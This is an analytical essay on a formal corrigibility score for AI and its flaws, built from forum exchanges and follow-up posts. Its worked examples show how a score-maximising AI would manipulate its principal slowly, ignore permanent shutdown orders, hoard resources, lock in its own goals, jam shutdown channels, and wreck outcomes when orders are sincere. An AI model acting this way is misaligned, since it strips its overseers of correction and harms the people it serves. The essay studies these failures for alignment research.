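The Kullback–Leibler divergence makes this worse because its value depends on the order of the two distributions. If there were no propagandist and the AI itself moved the principal from 50/50 to 90/10, the factor would be about 0.69, which is a smaller penalty than the AI receives for preventing the same brainwashing. Reversing the order of the distributions swaps the two figures. Harms offered the function only as an example, but any version that compares the principal's values with those under the null policy counts protection as a change.

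Harms agreed and added that the AI couldn't even let its principal use a general tool, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. In the extreme, the AI might manipulate the principal on behalf of outsiders who would otherwise have done so themselves. If the AI had locked the propagandist out for some other reason, it could raise the factor from 0.60 back to 1 by manipulating the principal as the propagandist would have. Harms called his version "obviously inadequate".

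The commenter's main worry was broader. They had long doubted that corrigibility could remove the need to understand human values, because without that understanding nobody can tell whether an AI is manipulating them. They thought Harms's work supported this doubt, and that there had been essentially no progress on the problem over the years. They were also disappointed after the optimistic tone of the earlier posts, and wished Harms had warned readers that his idea of corrigibility depended heavily on a notion of manipulation that nobody yet understood well.

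Harms apologized for that, but he still thought corrigibility was promising because his formula doesn't require anyone to write down human values before building the machine. The machine does have to develop at least a rough grasp of those values so that it can avoid disrupting them. This reduces the programmers' work, but it doesn't protect the principal if the machine's grasp is wrong, because the machine's own estimate decides what counts as a disruption.

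### Freezing for a minute

The commenter also asked what the principal would value under the null policy, since the world would be different if the AI never did anything, and the principal's values would develop differently in it. Harms replied by comparing over a shorter period. He imagined an AI that flips a quantum coin every minute, with one chance in 10³⁰ of freezing for that minute, and otherwise acts normally. The principal's values under the null policy are then whatever the principal would value if the AI happened to freeze now, which he expected to be roughly what the principal already values.

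With this comparison, an AI that builds a fortress on request loses little of its score. The principal's values may end up far from where they would have been if the AI had never acted. But in any given minute the fortress stands whether or not the AI freezes, so the two distributions of the principal's values nearly match.

The freezing minute removes most of the penalty for defending the principal, but it also removes most of the penalty for slow manipulation by the AI. Suppose the AI moves the principal from 50/50 to 90/10 over 1,000 minutes, by 0.04 percentage points a minute. The Kullback–Leibler divergence for so small a shift is tiny, so the factor for each minute is above 0.999999. The 1,000 factors multiply to about 0.9996, compared with 0.69 for making the whole change at once. Harms's reply dealt with defence and didn't consider gradual manipulation.

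### Ordinary influence

Another commenter suggested allowing the AI a normal amount of influence. If the principal asks for a philosophy lesson, for example, the AI should affect the principal's opinions about as much as such lessons usually do. It shouldn't try to leave every opinion unchanged or steer the principal through subtly chosen explanations. The AI could compare simple ways of carrying out the instruction and avoid any that would have an unusually large or strange effect on the principal's values. The commenter wanted exceptions for straightforward ways of protecting the principal's safety and means of communication.

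Under this proposal, a tutor who moves the student to 80/20 could be acceptable if most tutors have a similar effect. An AI that moves the student to 99/1 would stand out, and so would an AI that works hard to keep the student at exactly 50/50. The proposal handles the philosophy lesson better than the similarity factor does.

Harms liked the idea but worried about the details. He imagined a Propagandist who gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. If a request for a philosophy lesson comes with an influence budget, the AI might use the budget to make a deal with the Propagandist. The commenter replied that both the amount and the manner of influence should be ordinary, and that the AI should ask about anything doubtful. They weren't sure the AI should always refuse such a deal, since it could ask its principal about the offer. If an insurance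 company wanted to pay a smoker to quit, for example, the smoker might see both the money and the new habits as improvements.

Deciding what counts as ordinary influence is also difficult. Advertisers and political campaigns routinely influence people in ways those people would object to if they noticed, so an AI that copied common practice would sometimes manipulate people. A list of approved practices would bring back the hand-written rules that the formula was meant to replace.

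### Wants and orders

Seth Herd, another forum member, thought the problem might be easier than that. As he understood it, a corrigible AI wants whatever its principal wants at the time. If the principal doesn't want anyone to manipulate their future values, neither does the AI, and if the principal wants to stay informed but protected, the AI works out how to balance the two.

Harms replied that this wasn't his proposal. He described a Monday version of himself who wishes his Tuesday self would want to exercise but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that acted on Monday's wishes might make the change anyway. Harms thought a corrigible AI should ignore the wish and follow Monday's instructions, even if the mistrust is unjustified. He agreed that it could follow an explicit command to bring about certain values later. But the similarity factor makes no exception for commands,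 so obeying one like this would lower any score that covers the principal's later values.

Herd answered that he both wanted and didn't want to be manipulated into exercising, so his AI should ask him what he meant. Harms thought this sounded vulnerable to the problem of fully updated deference, in which an AI stops listening to its principal once it believes it fully knows what the principal wants.

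*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains the mechanism. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot shares a human's goal but has to learn what it is. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the plan and lets the human switch it off, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

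If the robot is sure that the plan is worth 10, however, asking and not asking are both worth 10, so it has no reason to ask. Even a slight drawback to asking, such as a minute's delay, would then make it act on its own. A robot that is sure but mistaken goes ahead with a plan that the human would have stopped.

Harms asked Herd where his proposal drew the line between what a principal wants and what they say. If a person writes in their diary that they want the AI to do something, the entry is good evidence of their wishes, so perhaps the AI should obey it. An AI that could read people's innermost desires using nanomachines might arrange the world to match them and refuse an order to shut down because it judged that stopping would serve those desires badly. Harms compared this AI to the queen's mind-reading servants, who leave her with no power.

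Herd agreed that an AI acting on what he wants would be fine, but only if it got the sense of "want" exactly right. An AI could correctly see that he would enjoy life in a machine that convinced him he was the world's celebrated hero, when he had hoped it would make the real world good for everyone. He therefore preferred AIs that follow instructions and check what the instructions mean, an approach he called "do what I mean and check".

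Harms expected corrigible AIs to do what their principals mean, but he thought this aim left too much open to be the target of training. In his example, Alice sends an AI to buy groceries. The AI understands the request and has spare computing power while it shops. Doing what she meant doesn't settle how to use that power, and Harms feared that training for obedience alone might produce an AI that subtly manipulates Alice while obeying her. A corrigible AI would spend the time thinking about how to empower her and how its own aims might differ from hers. Herd accepted that his approach put much of the difficulty back on the people in charge, and he expected them to choose it anyway.

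## Shutting down when told, once and over many days

After combining empowerment and similarity into one score, Harms returned to the three-step shutdown game and asked what an AI would do if it followed the highest-scoring policy. With a single order, the AI's behavior was close to what Soares and colleagues had been looking for. The behavior was much worse when the principal could give orders on many days.

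### One order

Harms divides the AI's policy into an early action, taken before the principal does anything, and a lookup table that gives the late action for every combination of the principal's values and action. This table assumes that the AI knows its principal's values perfectly when it responds. Harms expected a table that used only the principal's action to do just as well because, apart from the similarity factor, the score doesn't depend on the principal's real values.

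Suppose the AI can respond in two ways, by making paperclips or by shutting down. Half of the value functions in Q assign 50 to paperclips and −50 to a shutdown, and the other half do the reverse. The principal always orders what they want. Their power under the null policy is 0, because an AI that does nothing ignores every order. The table then has four possible versions:

| Response to "carry on" | Response to "shut down" | Principal's power |
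|---|---|---|
| Makes paperclips | Shuts down | 50 |
| Makes paperclips | Makes paperclips | 0 |
| Shuts down | Shuts down | 0 |
| Shuts down | Makes paperclips | −50 |

The AI obeys an order to shut down because only the first version gives the principal positive power. It doesn't shut down before the order comes, even if it knows what the order will be. Harms considers a case where the principal almost certainly wants the AI off. Shutting down at once would give them what they want, but their order would then change nothing, as in the third row, and their power would be 0. Power is an average over Q, and Q still gives half its weight to wanting paperclips, whatever the AI knows about the real principal.

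The AI also gains nothing by controlling which order comes. In the 2015 game, any gap between its score when the button was pressed and its score when it wasn't gave the AI a reason to interfere. Here the principal's power is 50 before they speak, whatever they say. If the AI frightened half of the people who want a shutdown into saying "carry on", power would fall to 25. Power would fall to 0 if the AI killed the principal, covered the button in concrete, or built a helper machine that kept making paperclips after a shutdown order. The AI therefore has a reason to build obedient helpers, and Soares and colleagues could not get that behavior from an AI with equal payoffs.

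Harms expected the early action to be preparation. The AI would leave the principal's values alone, because changing them lowers the similarity factor, but it would help the principal express them. If the principal gives the wrong order one time in five, their power in the example is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30. If the AI reduces the errors to one in twenty, their power rises to 45. The AI would also prepare to carry out many different orders. Suppose a third of the values in Q favor paperclips, a third staples and a third a shutdown, with 50 for the favorite and −50 for the others. An AI without a staple machine shuts down when someone asks for staples, and the principal's power is about 33. Building the machine in advance raises it to about 67. The AI would build it even if it were sure that its real principal had no use for staples.

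### Reading values from an order

To make the argument general, Harms supposed that the principal's action reveals their whole value function, apart from a tiny chance of error. He then imagined a very capable AI that works out the values behind the order and puts the domain into the best possible state according to them. Power becomes:

```
power(x) ≈ E[ v( best(v) ) − v( best(v′) ) ]    with  v ~ Q,  v′ ~ Q
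```

Here best(v) is the outcome that the values v rate highest. The first term is how much someone likes the world the AI would make for them, and the second is how much they like the world it would make for somebody else. For the queen's three dishes, the result is a little over 50, which is what she reaches when neither she nor her servants make mistakes. The environment x no longer appears on the right-hand side, so once the AI can do all this, nothing else in the situation affects the principal's power. Harms concluded that the best policy is to preserve the principal's values, help the principal express them and then carry them out.

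This argument depends on the assumption that the AI simply optimizes for the decoded values. Harms didn't derive this assumption from the score, and in November 2025 he found that an AI whose table also takes the principal's real values as input can score just as well without obeying sincere orders.

In 2024 he had already noticed that, because the formula subtracts the baseline term, an AI can raise the score by making each person's ideal world worse according to everyone else's values. He called this "somewhat worrying" and wasn't sure how much it mattered. In the paperclip example, suppose the AI can either shut down quietly or wreck the paperclip machines as it shuts down. People who want a shutdown don't care about the machines and assign 50 to both options, but people who want paperclips assign −50 to a quiet shutdown and −100 to a destructive one. Wrecking the machines leaves the first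 term at 50 and lowers the baseline term from 0 to −12.5, so the principal's power rises from 50 to 62.5.

When the AI responds only to orders, it generally scores highest by choosing the outcome whose value to the people who would give the order it received is furthest above its average value across Q. That is often the outcome they asked for. But when the AI could please the person giving the order in several ways, the one that other people would hate most scores highest.

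Harms saw a more basic gap in his solution. In the original game, the AI is supposed to do something useful before it shuts down, but in his version its early action is only preparation. To cover the whole problem, the principal has to act at least twice, first to order paperclips and later to order a shutdown.

### Scoring every day

The single-order diagram also treats the principal's values as fixed. Values come before actions in it, so nothing the AI does once the principal has started to act can affect them, which isn't true of real people. Harms therefore gave each time step its own environment, values and action. Monday's values affect Tuesday's indirectly, through the person's brain, which is part of Tuesday's environment.

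He kept a single domain for the whole period, because people care about the future and the past as well as the present. Someone's values on Monday can assign a number to how things stand on Friday. The formulas then apply to each step t separately, with everything the principal wants and does at other steps counted as part of the environment:

```
power_t(x) =
    E[ v(d) ]     with  v, v′ ~ Q,   a  ~ P(A_t | x, v),    d  ~ P(D | x, v′, a)
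  − E[ v(d′) ]    with  v, v′ ~ Q,   a′ ~ P(A_t | x, v′),   d′ ~ P(D | x, v′, a′)

empowerment_t(π) = E[ power_t(x) ]    with  x  ~ P(X up to t | π)
                 − E[ power_t(x′) ]   with  x′ ~ P(X up to t | π₀)

averageCorrigibility(π) =
    (1/T) × sum over t of   empowerment_t(π) × sim( P(V_t | π), P(V_t | π₀) )
```

T is the number of steps, and A_t and V_t are the principal's action and values at step t. Each step has its own empowerment and similarity factor. The AI's score is the plain average of their products, so an order on the first day counts as much as an order on the last.

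Harms called this the simple approach but rejected it because he found that it gives past orders permanent weight, makes the AI reluctant to shut down or use up resources, and can reward brainwashing. He thought any one of these would be a good reason to reject the score.

### Orders that never lapse

Suppose the principal tells the AI on the first day to turn everything it can reach into paperclips, and later changes their mind. Under the average, making paperclips still empowers the first day's principal, and the first day's term stays in the sum. Harms wrote that no number of later orders would erase that term.

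The formula can leave the AI with no reason to prefer the principal's newer order to an older one. In one example, the principal orders the AI to cut down a forest on the first day and to spare it on the second, and the AI acts only after both orders. Half of the value functions in Q assign 50 to cutting down the forest and −50 to sparing it, and the other half assign the reverse. If the AI follows only the first order, the principal's power is 50 on the first day and 0 on the second, for an average of 25. If it follows only the second, the figures are 0 and 50, and the average is again 25. If an early start on the felling had raised the first day's figure to 60, the AI would cut down the forest.

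Enough later orders can outweigh the first one, but they can't cancel it, so Harms's statement is true in that sense. The AI would go on making paperclips wherever this caused the later principals little loss.

Harms wasn't sure whether this is good or bad. An order to make the world good would also survive, even if the principal later developed a brain tumor and tried to reverse the order. But the behavior is hard to reconcile with what he wanted from a corrigible AI. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes a test in which a principal gives a model detailed instructions and then contradicts them. The model passes if it puts the new instructions first. An AI that maximized the average score would pass only when the new instructions were worth more.

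### Refusing to stop for tomorrow's sake

An AI can score higher by ignoring a shutdown order, because the score is an average that weights every day equally, and an AI that has shut down adds no empowerment on later days. Suppose the period lasts ten days, an active and obedient AI adds 50 points of empowerment a day, and the similarity factor stays at 1. On the third day the principal orders a permanent shutdown. If the AI obeys, it scores 50 on each of the first three days and 0 on the other seven, for an average of 15. If it ignores the order, it scores 0 on the third day, because the principal's order had no effect, and 50 on each of the other nine, for an average of 45.

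| Day of the shutdown order | Average if the AI obeys | Average if the AI ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 |
| 6 | 30 | 45 |
| 9 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | 50 | 45 |

The AI prefers to obey only on the last day. Ignoring every shutdown order would lose somewhat more points, because some of the principals in Q would want a shutdown on the other days too. But even if this took 10 points off each of those nine days, the average would be 36, still more than twice the score for obeying on the third day.

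The example assumes that nobody can switch the AI back on. If the principal could easily restart it, the days after the shutdown would be worth nearly as much as before, since the principal could still get whatever they asked for. The conflict is therefore greatest when the principal wants to shut the AI down permanently, which is the case that matters most in a safety argument.

Potham and Harms, by contrast, intend a corrigible model to protect itself only to stay available to its principal, and to let a shutdown command override that motive immediately.

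The same reasoning makes the AI hoard resources. Suppose the principal has a stock of timber and tells the AI on the first day to build a shed with all of it. Carrying out the order adds 50 points to that day. Keeping the timber would give the principal 10 more points of power on each of the nine remaining days, because they could still decide to use it for a fence or a fire. That totals 90 points against 50, so the AI doesn't build the shed. The principal can't change this by explaining that they will never need the timber, because the AI evaluates the later days with values drawn from Q, regardless of any evidence about what the principal will really want.

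Some thrift is part of the intended behavior. In an appendix of training examples, Potham and Harms describe an agent that notices it is using more resources than it needs. Because the principal can use saved resources later but can't recover spent ones, the agent cuts its consumption a little and asks whether it has struck the right balance. In another example, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the cans that are still good to a food bank. They label this behavior not corrigible. An AI that maximized the average score would have a reason to keep the cans, in case a later version of the principal needed food.

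### Copying a replacement that nobody built

The null policy that the similarity factor uses for comparison becomes strange to imagine over many days. Harms reasoned that if the AI did nothing at all, the principal would probably switch it off and build another. If the AI expects its replacement to change the principal's values over the years, it has a reason to make the same changes itself.

In the ten-day example, suppose the replacement would arrive on the fourth day and move the principal from 50/50 to 90/10 on some question. An AI that leaves its principal at 50/50 has a similarity factor of 0.60 from then on, the same as for blocking a propagandist, so its average is (3 × 50 + 7 × 30) ÷ 10 = 36. An AI that moves the principal to 90/10 on the same schedule scores the full 50. Unlike the propagandist, the replacement is imaginary, because the real AI's existence has made it unnecessary.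 Harms added that the effect could reinforce itself, since if the real AI brainwashes people for this reason, that is evidence that a replacement would do so too.

Another fault, which Harms didn't list, is that negative empowerment can now give the AI a reason to change the principal's values. Suppose the AI closes the principal's workshop for repairs on the tenth day, leaving them with 20 points less power than they would have had without an AI. If the other nine days are worth 50 each, the average is 43. Changing the principal's values that day so that the similarity factor drops from 1 to 0.1 raises the day's score from −20 to −2 and the average to 44.8. The null policy no longer prevents this, because it scores 0 on all ten days, so the AI does better by brainwashing the principal on the bad day.

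### Being present

Harms thought most of these problems would ease if the AI gave much more weight to the present than to the past or the future. But a policy covers every situation the AI will ever meet, so no single moment counts as its present. The averaged score even let the policy use a separate lookup table for each day, which assumes the AI always knows the date.

Harms removed this freedom by requiring the same table for every step. The AI can still behave differently on Tuesday than on Monday, but only if it observes something different, such as a clock or a memory of what it did on Monday. If it can't tell two situations apart, it has to act with the same probabilities in both. This also requires a fixed set of possible inputs and outputs for the whole period. Harms considered the restriction reasonable because a real machine has to infer the time from its surroundings.

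He then replaced the equal weights in the average with the AI's own beliefs about when it is:

```
score(π) = sum over t of   P(now is t | inputs) × empowerment_t(π) × sim( P(V_t | π), P(V_t | π₀) )
```

An AI that is certain of the date considers only that day's term. Strictly, each step contains an early action and a late one, so the AI also has to estimate which one it is about to take.

Suppose that on the third day of the ten-day example the AI is 90% sure of the date and spreads the other 10% evenly over the other nine days. Then obeying the shutdown order scores about 46, and ignoring it scores 5. The AI obeys as long as it is more than about 44% sure that it is the third day. With the same weights, it builds the shed, because the order is worth 45 and the lost timber only 1. In the forest case, if the AI is 90% sure that it is the second day, following the newer order scores 45 and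 following the older one scores 5.

The solution depends on what day the AI thinks it is. If the AI has just restarted without its memory and thinks all ten days are equally likely, the weights are equal again, and ignoring the shutdown order scores 45 while obeying it scores 15. Someone who wanted the AI to resist its principal could try to confuse it about the date.

Weighting the present doesn't stop the AI from copying an imaginary replacement. On the eighth day, brainwashing the principal would still score 50 for that day, and leaving them alone would score 30. To address this, Harms proposed the same change of baseline as in his freezing minute. That change also helps with the negative day, because an AI that could do nothing for just that day would score 0, which is better than −2.

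Harms worried that caring only about the present might be too extreme. The AI could still make long plans, because today's principal may care about next year and the domain includes next year. But the similarity factor would protect only today's values, so the AI could arrange for the principal to wake up tomorrow with different ones. Harms suggested spreading the weight a little over nearby times, or keeping the focus on today's power but adding a penalty for manipulating past or future versions of the principal. He hoped this might also produce an AI that checks with its principal and keeps to a local scope, though he called both hopes wishful thinking. He described the whole effort as a starting point.

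He also left open what happens when the principal dies. A dead principal gives no orders, so their power is 0 whatever the AI does, and an AI certain of the date has no reason to prefer shutting down to any other action. If the AI assigns even a 1% chance to it being an earlier day, when the principal was alive, only that possibility affects its choice, and it goes back to carrying out old orders.

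### Freezing today's goal

In November 2025, Towards_Keeperhood objected that an AI focused on the present would try to keep caring about that same moment. Otherwise, it would stop caring tomorrow about being corrigible to today's principal and care about tomorrow's principal instead. It could prevent this change by modifying itself now, and would then keep pursuing the first day's task, however long it took. Alternatively, the AI might not care about later events at all, which would make it bad at long-range planning.

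The worry also arose in earlier work on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by scoring its behavior with a reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers agents that always judge the future by their current reward function, even though someone may later change it. Such an agent can make plans that its later self will not follow, which researchers call time inconsistency. The paper cites Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents would avoid this by protecting their reward function, so that their later actions also serve the current one. Under the paper's assumptions, the only instrumental goal concerning the reward function that an agent can have, if it takes its own inconsistency into account, is to preserve that function. In an example with rocks and diamonds, the best such agent keeps away from the user and the reward function's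 parameters, and goes on gathering rocks. The paper separately models agents that ignore their inconsistency.

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) adds that an AI unable or unwilling to change its preferences might instead constrain its future self to follow its current plan. It urges programmers who can choose an AI's utility function to choose a time-consistent one. Harms's present-weighted score goes against this advice by design, because its weights shift forward as time passes.

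Harms first replied from intuition. If a corrigible AI noticed the problem and thought its principal hadn't, it would tell the principal that tomorrow's AI might not be corrigible to today's principal, and ask whether that was a flaw they wanted to fix. If the principal already knew, the AI would leave things as they were, since the principal could change them at any time.

Harms then argued from the mathematics. If the AI cares only about one day, everything after that day can count as part of the domain, as in the single-order case. If the principal's order then shows that they want the AI to serve them above all their later selves, the AI will modify its future self to do so. If the order shows that they want the AI to stay responsive to their later selves, Harms expected it not to modify itself.

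The hard case is an ordinary order such as "make paperclips", which doesn't mention the future. Harms thought the answer depended on which of the possible principals in Q would give this order. If almost all of them cared only about paperclips, the AI would lock itself into making paperclips, which he agreed would be a problem.

The baseline term widens this danger. Suppose a tenth of the principals in Q would say "make paperclips". Half of them care only about paperclips and would gain 40 points if the AI locked itself into the job. The other half want some paperclips today and the freedom to change their minds tomorrow, and they would lose 80 points. Everyone who would give some other order would also lose 80. On average, the people who give the order would lose 20 points from locking in, and Q as a whole would lose 74. Because the formula subtracts the baseline, the principal's power rises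 by 0.1 × (74 − 20), or 5.4 points. The AI would therefore lock itself in even though this hurts the people who give the order on average, for the same reason that it would wreck the machines while shutting down.

Towards_Keeperhood accepted Harms's reply about the present but still had some general worries, including how hard it might be to train a competitive AI whose basic preferences are all short-term.

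### Stopping in the middle of a task

Towards_Keeperhood's other objection concerned the case that had led Harms to add more steps. The single-order case now looked fine to them, but they also wanted to be able to give an AI a task and then tell it to shut down while it was working. The AI would score higher by fulfilling the values it had inferred from the first order, so the difficulty is to keep it from blocking the shutdown order in the meantime. They suspected that this needed a different formula from the averaged one, and asked whether Harms's approach could be extended to cover it.

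Weighting the present makes an AI obey a shutdown order if it hears the order and knows what day it is, as the ten-day example showed. But the AI may still gain by blocking the order in advance. Suppose that on the first day the principal can order a bridge, which half of Q values at 50 and the other half at −50, and that there is a 40% chance that a principal who orders one will call a halt on the third day. If the AI leaves the principal able to call a halt, a principal who orders a bridge gets one only 60% of the time, and the first day's power is 30. If the AI jams the channel for shutdown orders on the first day, that power rises to 50. An AI that is 90% sure that it is the first day therefore gains 18 points by jamming the channel and loses at most 5 from the later days.

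This calculation assumes that people who order a bridge want it finished even if they later change their minds. Harms's reply about self-modification suggests a solution, because many people who order a bridge would rather keep the option of stopping. A principal could also state this preference when giving the order. But the outcome would then depend on how Q weights such people, and the baseline term could still make the wrong choice score higher, as it does for the paperclip order.

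Harms replied that his answer was getting long and mathematical and might become a separate post. The post he published later that month, on the flaws in his formula, doesn't address stopping an AI in the middle of a task.

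## An AI that ruins the world when the order is sincere

Harms published his post about the flaws on 19 November 2025. The worst flaw was in the single-order case, which Towards_Keeperhood had recently told him looked fine. Harms had realized that an AI maximizing its principal's power would carry out insincere orders and respond to sincere ones by making the world as bad as it could.

### What the AI can compare

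To make the problem easy to see, Harms simplified the formula. He assumed that an order reveals exactly the values behind it, and that the AI is strong enough to bring about any outcome in the domain. A single function f then describes everything the AI does. Its first input is the values the principal really holds, its second is the values that the order expresses, and its output is an outcome. Power becomes:

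```
power = E[ v( f(v′, v) ) − v( f(v′, v′) ) ]    with  v ~ Q,  v′ ~ Q
```

In both the first half and the baseline term, a person with the values v′ gives the order, and the result is scored using v. The order expresses v in the first half and v′ in the baseline term. In Alice's palace, the first half pairs one person's order with another person's face, and the baseline term pairs a person's order with their own face.

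In 2024 Harms argued that the first half of the formula determines what the AI does. The order expresses v, and v scores the outcome, so the AI should bring about the outcome that v scores highest. In the baseline term the AI sees only v′, so it can't set out to make things bad for v in particular. If it disobeyed anyway in order to lower the baseline term, it would risk lowering the first half too. He concluded that the AI would obey even if it knew the principal's mind perfectly.

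The last step is wrong, because the AI can check whether its two inputs agree. In the first half, v and v′ are drawn separately and rarely agree, while in the baseline term they always agree. An AI that obeys when they differ and does damage when they agree keeps most of the first half and lowers the baseline term. When the two draws happen to agree in the first half, both halves contain the same outcome scored by the same values, so the difference is 0 however bad the outcome is. The AI doesn't need to know v to do damage, because it can choose something that scores badly under most of the value functions in Q.

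In the matched case, the order agrees with the principal's values. This case is rare in the first half of the formula but normal in life, since people who order pizza usually want pizza, and engineers who tell an AI to shut down usually want it to stop. The formula subtracts the baseline term, which describes what happens to people who mean what they say.

### Three diners

Suppose the principal is equally likely under Q to be any of three people. One loves pizza, one cake and one broccoli. Each values their own dish at 100 and the other two at 0. The AI can also burn the kitchen down, which all three value at −100.

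An obedient AI always serves the dish the person ordered, so the first term of the formula is 100. In the baseline term, a randomly chosen person places the order, so the scorer's favorite arrives a third of the time, for an average of 33.3. Power is the difference between the two terms, 66.7.

Suppose the AI serves the order when it differs from the person's real tastes and burns the kitchen when the two match. In the first half, the order and the tastes match by chance a third of the time, so the average is two-thirds of 100 plus a third of −100, or 33.3. In the baseline term they always match, so the kitchen always burns and the average is −100. Power is 33.3 − (−100), or 133.3.

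| | Always obeys | Ruins everything in the matched case |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 100 | 33.3 |
| Baseline term | 33.3 | −100 |
| Power | 66.7 | 133.3 |
| What a sincere diner gets | Their dish, worth 100 | A burned kitchen, worth −100 |

Burning the kitchen doubles the score and leaves every sincere diner 200 points worse off, the largest loss the scale allows.

The damage lowers the first half by less when the list of possible principals is longer. With 1,000 equally likely diners, each with a different favorite dish, a chance match in the first half happens only once in 1,000 times. Ruining the matched case then lowers the first half from 100 to 99.8 and the baseline term from 0.1 to −100, so power rises from 99.9 to 199.8. Harms intended Q to cover every possible value function, so the loss in the first half would be close to zero.

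### Whose values count

The general result comes from collecting every place in the formula where a particular response appears. Suppose the principal really holds the values w, the order expresses w, and the AI responds with the outcome d. The contributions are:

```
first half adds        Q(w) × Q(w) × w(d)
baseline subtracts     Q(w) × ( sum over every v of        Q(v) × v(d) )
total               =  − Q(w) × ( sum over every v except w of  Q(v) × v(d) )
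```

The baseline sum includes w itself, and that term exactly cancels the contribution from the first half. The principal's own values therefore drop out of the score, so the AI has no reason to help or harm the person who gave the order. It scores highest by choosing the outcome with the lowest Q-weighted value to everyone else.

If the order expresses u and the principal really holds different values w, the response appears only in the first half, where it adds Q(w) × Q(u) × u(d). The AI then maximizes u, so it carries out the order perfectly.

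The same result applies to the shutdown order that the formula was supposed to handle. Suppose the AI in the paperclip example has a third response, ignoring the order and wrecking the factory, which everyone values at −100. An engineer wants a shutdown and asks for one. The AI compares the responses only by the values of people who want paperclips. They value a shutdown at −50 and a wrecked factory at −100, so the AI wrecks the factory. Doing this in every matched case raises power from 50 to 75.

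The result still holds when principals make mistakes, as real ones do. If each of the three diners orders their own dish 90% of the time and each of the other two dishes 5% of the time, obedience gives a power of about 57, while burning the kitchen whenever diners order their own dish gives about 113. The AI that follows the second policy burns the kitchen on nine evenings in ten, and on the tenth it brings the dish the diner ordered by mistake. It still has a reason to help the diner order more carefully, because eliminating the mistakes would raise its score from 113 to 133.

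The principal can't prevent this by using a code either. Suppose pizza lovers agree to ask for cake, cake lovers for broccoli, and broccoli lovers for pizza. An AI that knows the code treats "cake" as a sincere request for pizza and burns the kitchen. If diners ordered at random, their orders would carry no information about their values and power would be 0 whatever the AI did, so it would have no reason to burn the kitchen but also no reason to cook.

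### Why the earlier examples looked safe

Harms's own examples from 2024 don't contain the flaw. The queen's toy Q is neutral about every dish, so nothing the servants bring can lower the average baseline term, and an AI that watches both Alice's face and her orders has no reason to sabotage dinner. The shutdown game is also safe because it allows only two responses. An AI sincerely ordered to shut down can only stop or make paperclips, and stopping is the one the other people in Q dislike.

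Adding one item to the queen's menu exposes the flaw. Suppose the kitchen can also serve spoiled meat, which every possible queen values at −100 and never orders. Power is about 43 with perfect servants, but it rises to about 85 if the servants bring spoiled meat whenever the order matches the face. The problem didn't appear with the toy Q because its possible queens had no dislikes in common.

The general result depends on how much the value functions in a realistic Q agree, which Harms didn't discuss. "As many paperclips as possible" and "as few paperclips as possible" are about equally simple, so a simplicity-weighted Q might contain nearly as many value functions that rate a given outcome highly as ones that rate it poorly. If every value function had an exact opposite with the same probability, every outcome would average 0 across Q. Only the term Q(w) × Q(w) × w(d) would then remain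 in the matched case, and the AI would obey.

But exact balance is a demanding requirement. Suppose the principal's value function has a probability of one in 10,000, and it assigns 100 to what the principal ordered and −100 to a world full of garbage. The ordered outcome averages 0 across Q. Garbage averages −0.2, because value functions with 50.1% of the probability in Q assign it −100 and the rest assign it 100. In the matched case, leaving out the common factor Q(w), obedience contributes 0.0001 × 100, or 0.01, while garbage contributes −0.01 + 0.2, or 0.19. The AI therefore fills the world with garbage, even though Q is only a tenth of a percentage point away from an even split.

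How the AI would ruin the world therefore depends on which values Q favors. Harms thought an easy way would be for the AI to make itself incorrigible and then turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage. He warned that it might also torture people in particularly ugly ways and try to do the same to aliens, because it would look for whatever would repel a being with typical values. This is plausible if most values in Q count torture as bad, but much less certain if Q consists mainly of short mathematical descriptions that have nothing to do with people. A Q learned from people's usual goals would remove that doubt by making torture a clear way to ruin the world, since people's values agree about torture far more than arbitrary value functions do.

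The damage also depends on the domain the sampled values cover. If they concern only dinner, the AI has a reason to spoil dinner but no reason to harm or protect anything else. Harms's simplified version gives the AI control of the whole domain, which could be very large for a very capable AI whose principals care about the wider world.

### What the similarity factor compares

The similarity factor was supposed to keep the AI from changing the principal's values, and burning the kitchen doesn't change them. In the single-order case, the principal already has those values when giving the order, and the AI burns the kitchen afterward. The principal's likely values are therefore the same as under the null policy, and the factor is 1.

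If an AI that does nothing leaves the three diners with a power of 0, the obedient policy scores 66.7 × 1 and the ruinous one 133.3 × 1, where the factor of 1 means that the policy leaves the diners' values undisturbed. If the ruinous policy did disturb those values while it prepared, the obedient policy would score higher only if the ruinous policy's factor fell below 0.5. Harms's separate measure of manipulation gives 0 to both policies, because neither lowers the principal's power or changes the principal's values. The factor might even leave the diner slightly worse off, since it gives the AI a reason to preserve the tastes by which the diner will judge the burned kitchen.

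Spreading the score over many days offers some protection, but Harms's later change removes it. Suppose there are ten days, each day's diner cares only about that day's dinner, and a burned kitchen stays burned. Once it has burned, nothing depends on anyone's order, so power is 0 from then on. Under the plain average, obeying every day scores 66.7, while burning the kitchen on the first day scores 133.3 ÷ 10, or 13.3. The best score, 73.3, comes from obeying for nine days and burning the kitchen on the tenth. Harms's change makes the weights follow the AI's beliefs about the date, so an AI that is sure of the date ignores the power lost on later days and burns the kitchen on the first evening.

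### If the AI sees only the order

The exploit requires some knowledge of what the principal really wants. In 2024, Harms expected an AI that saw only the order to score as well as one that also saw the principal's values. The example of the three diners contradicts this. With the same four outcomes, an AI that sees both can score 133.3, while an AI that sees only the order can score at most 66.7.

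The formula can favor burning the kitchen even when the AI's knowledge of the diner is imperfect. Suppose the AI guesses which of the three dishes is the diner's favorite from their face and, when it is wrong, is equally likely to name either of the other two. If its guess matches the order, the AI can serve the dish or burn the kitchen. Under the formula, burning the kitchen scores higher whenever the guess is right more than half the time. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and a system that had read someone's messages for a year could probably be right half the time.

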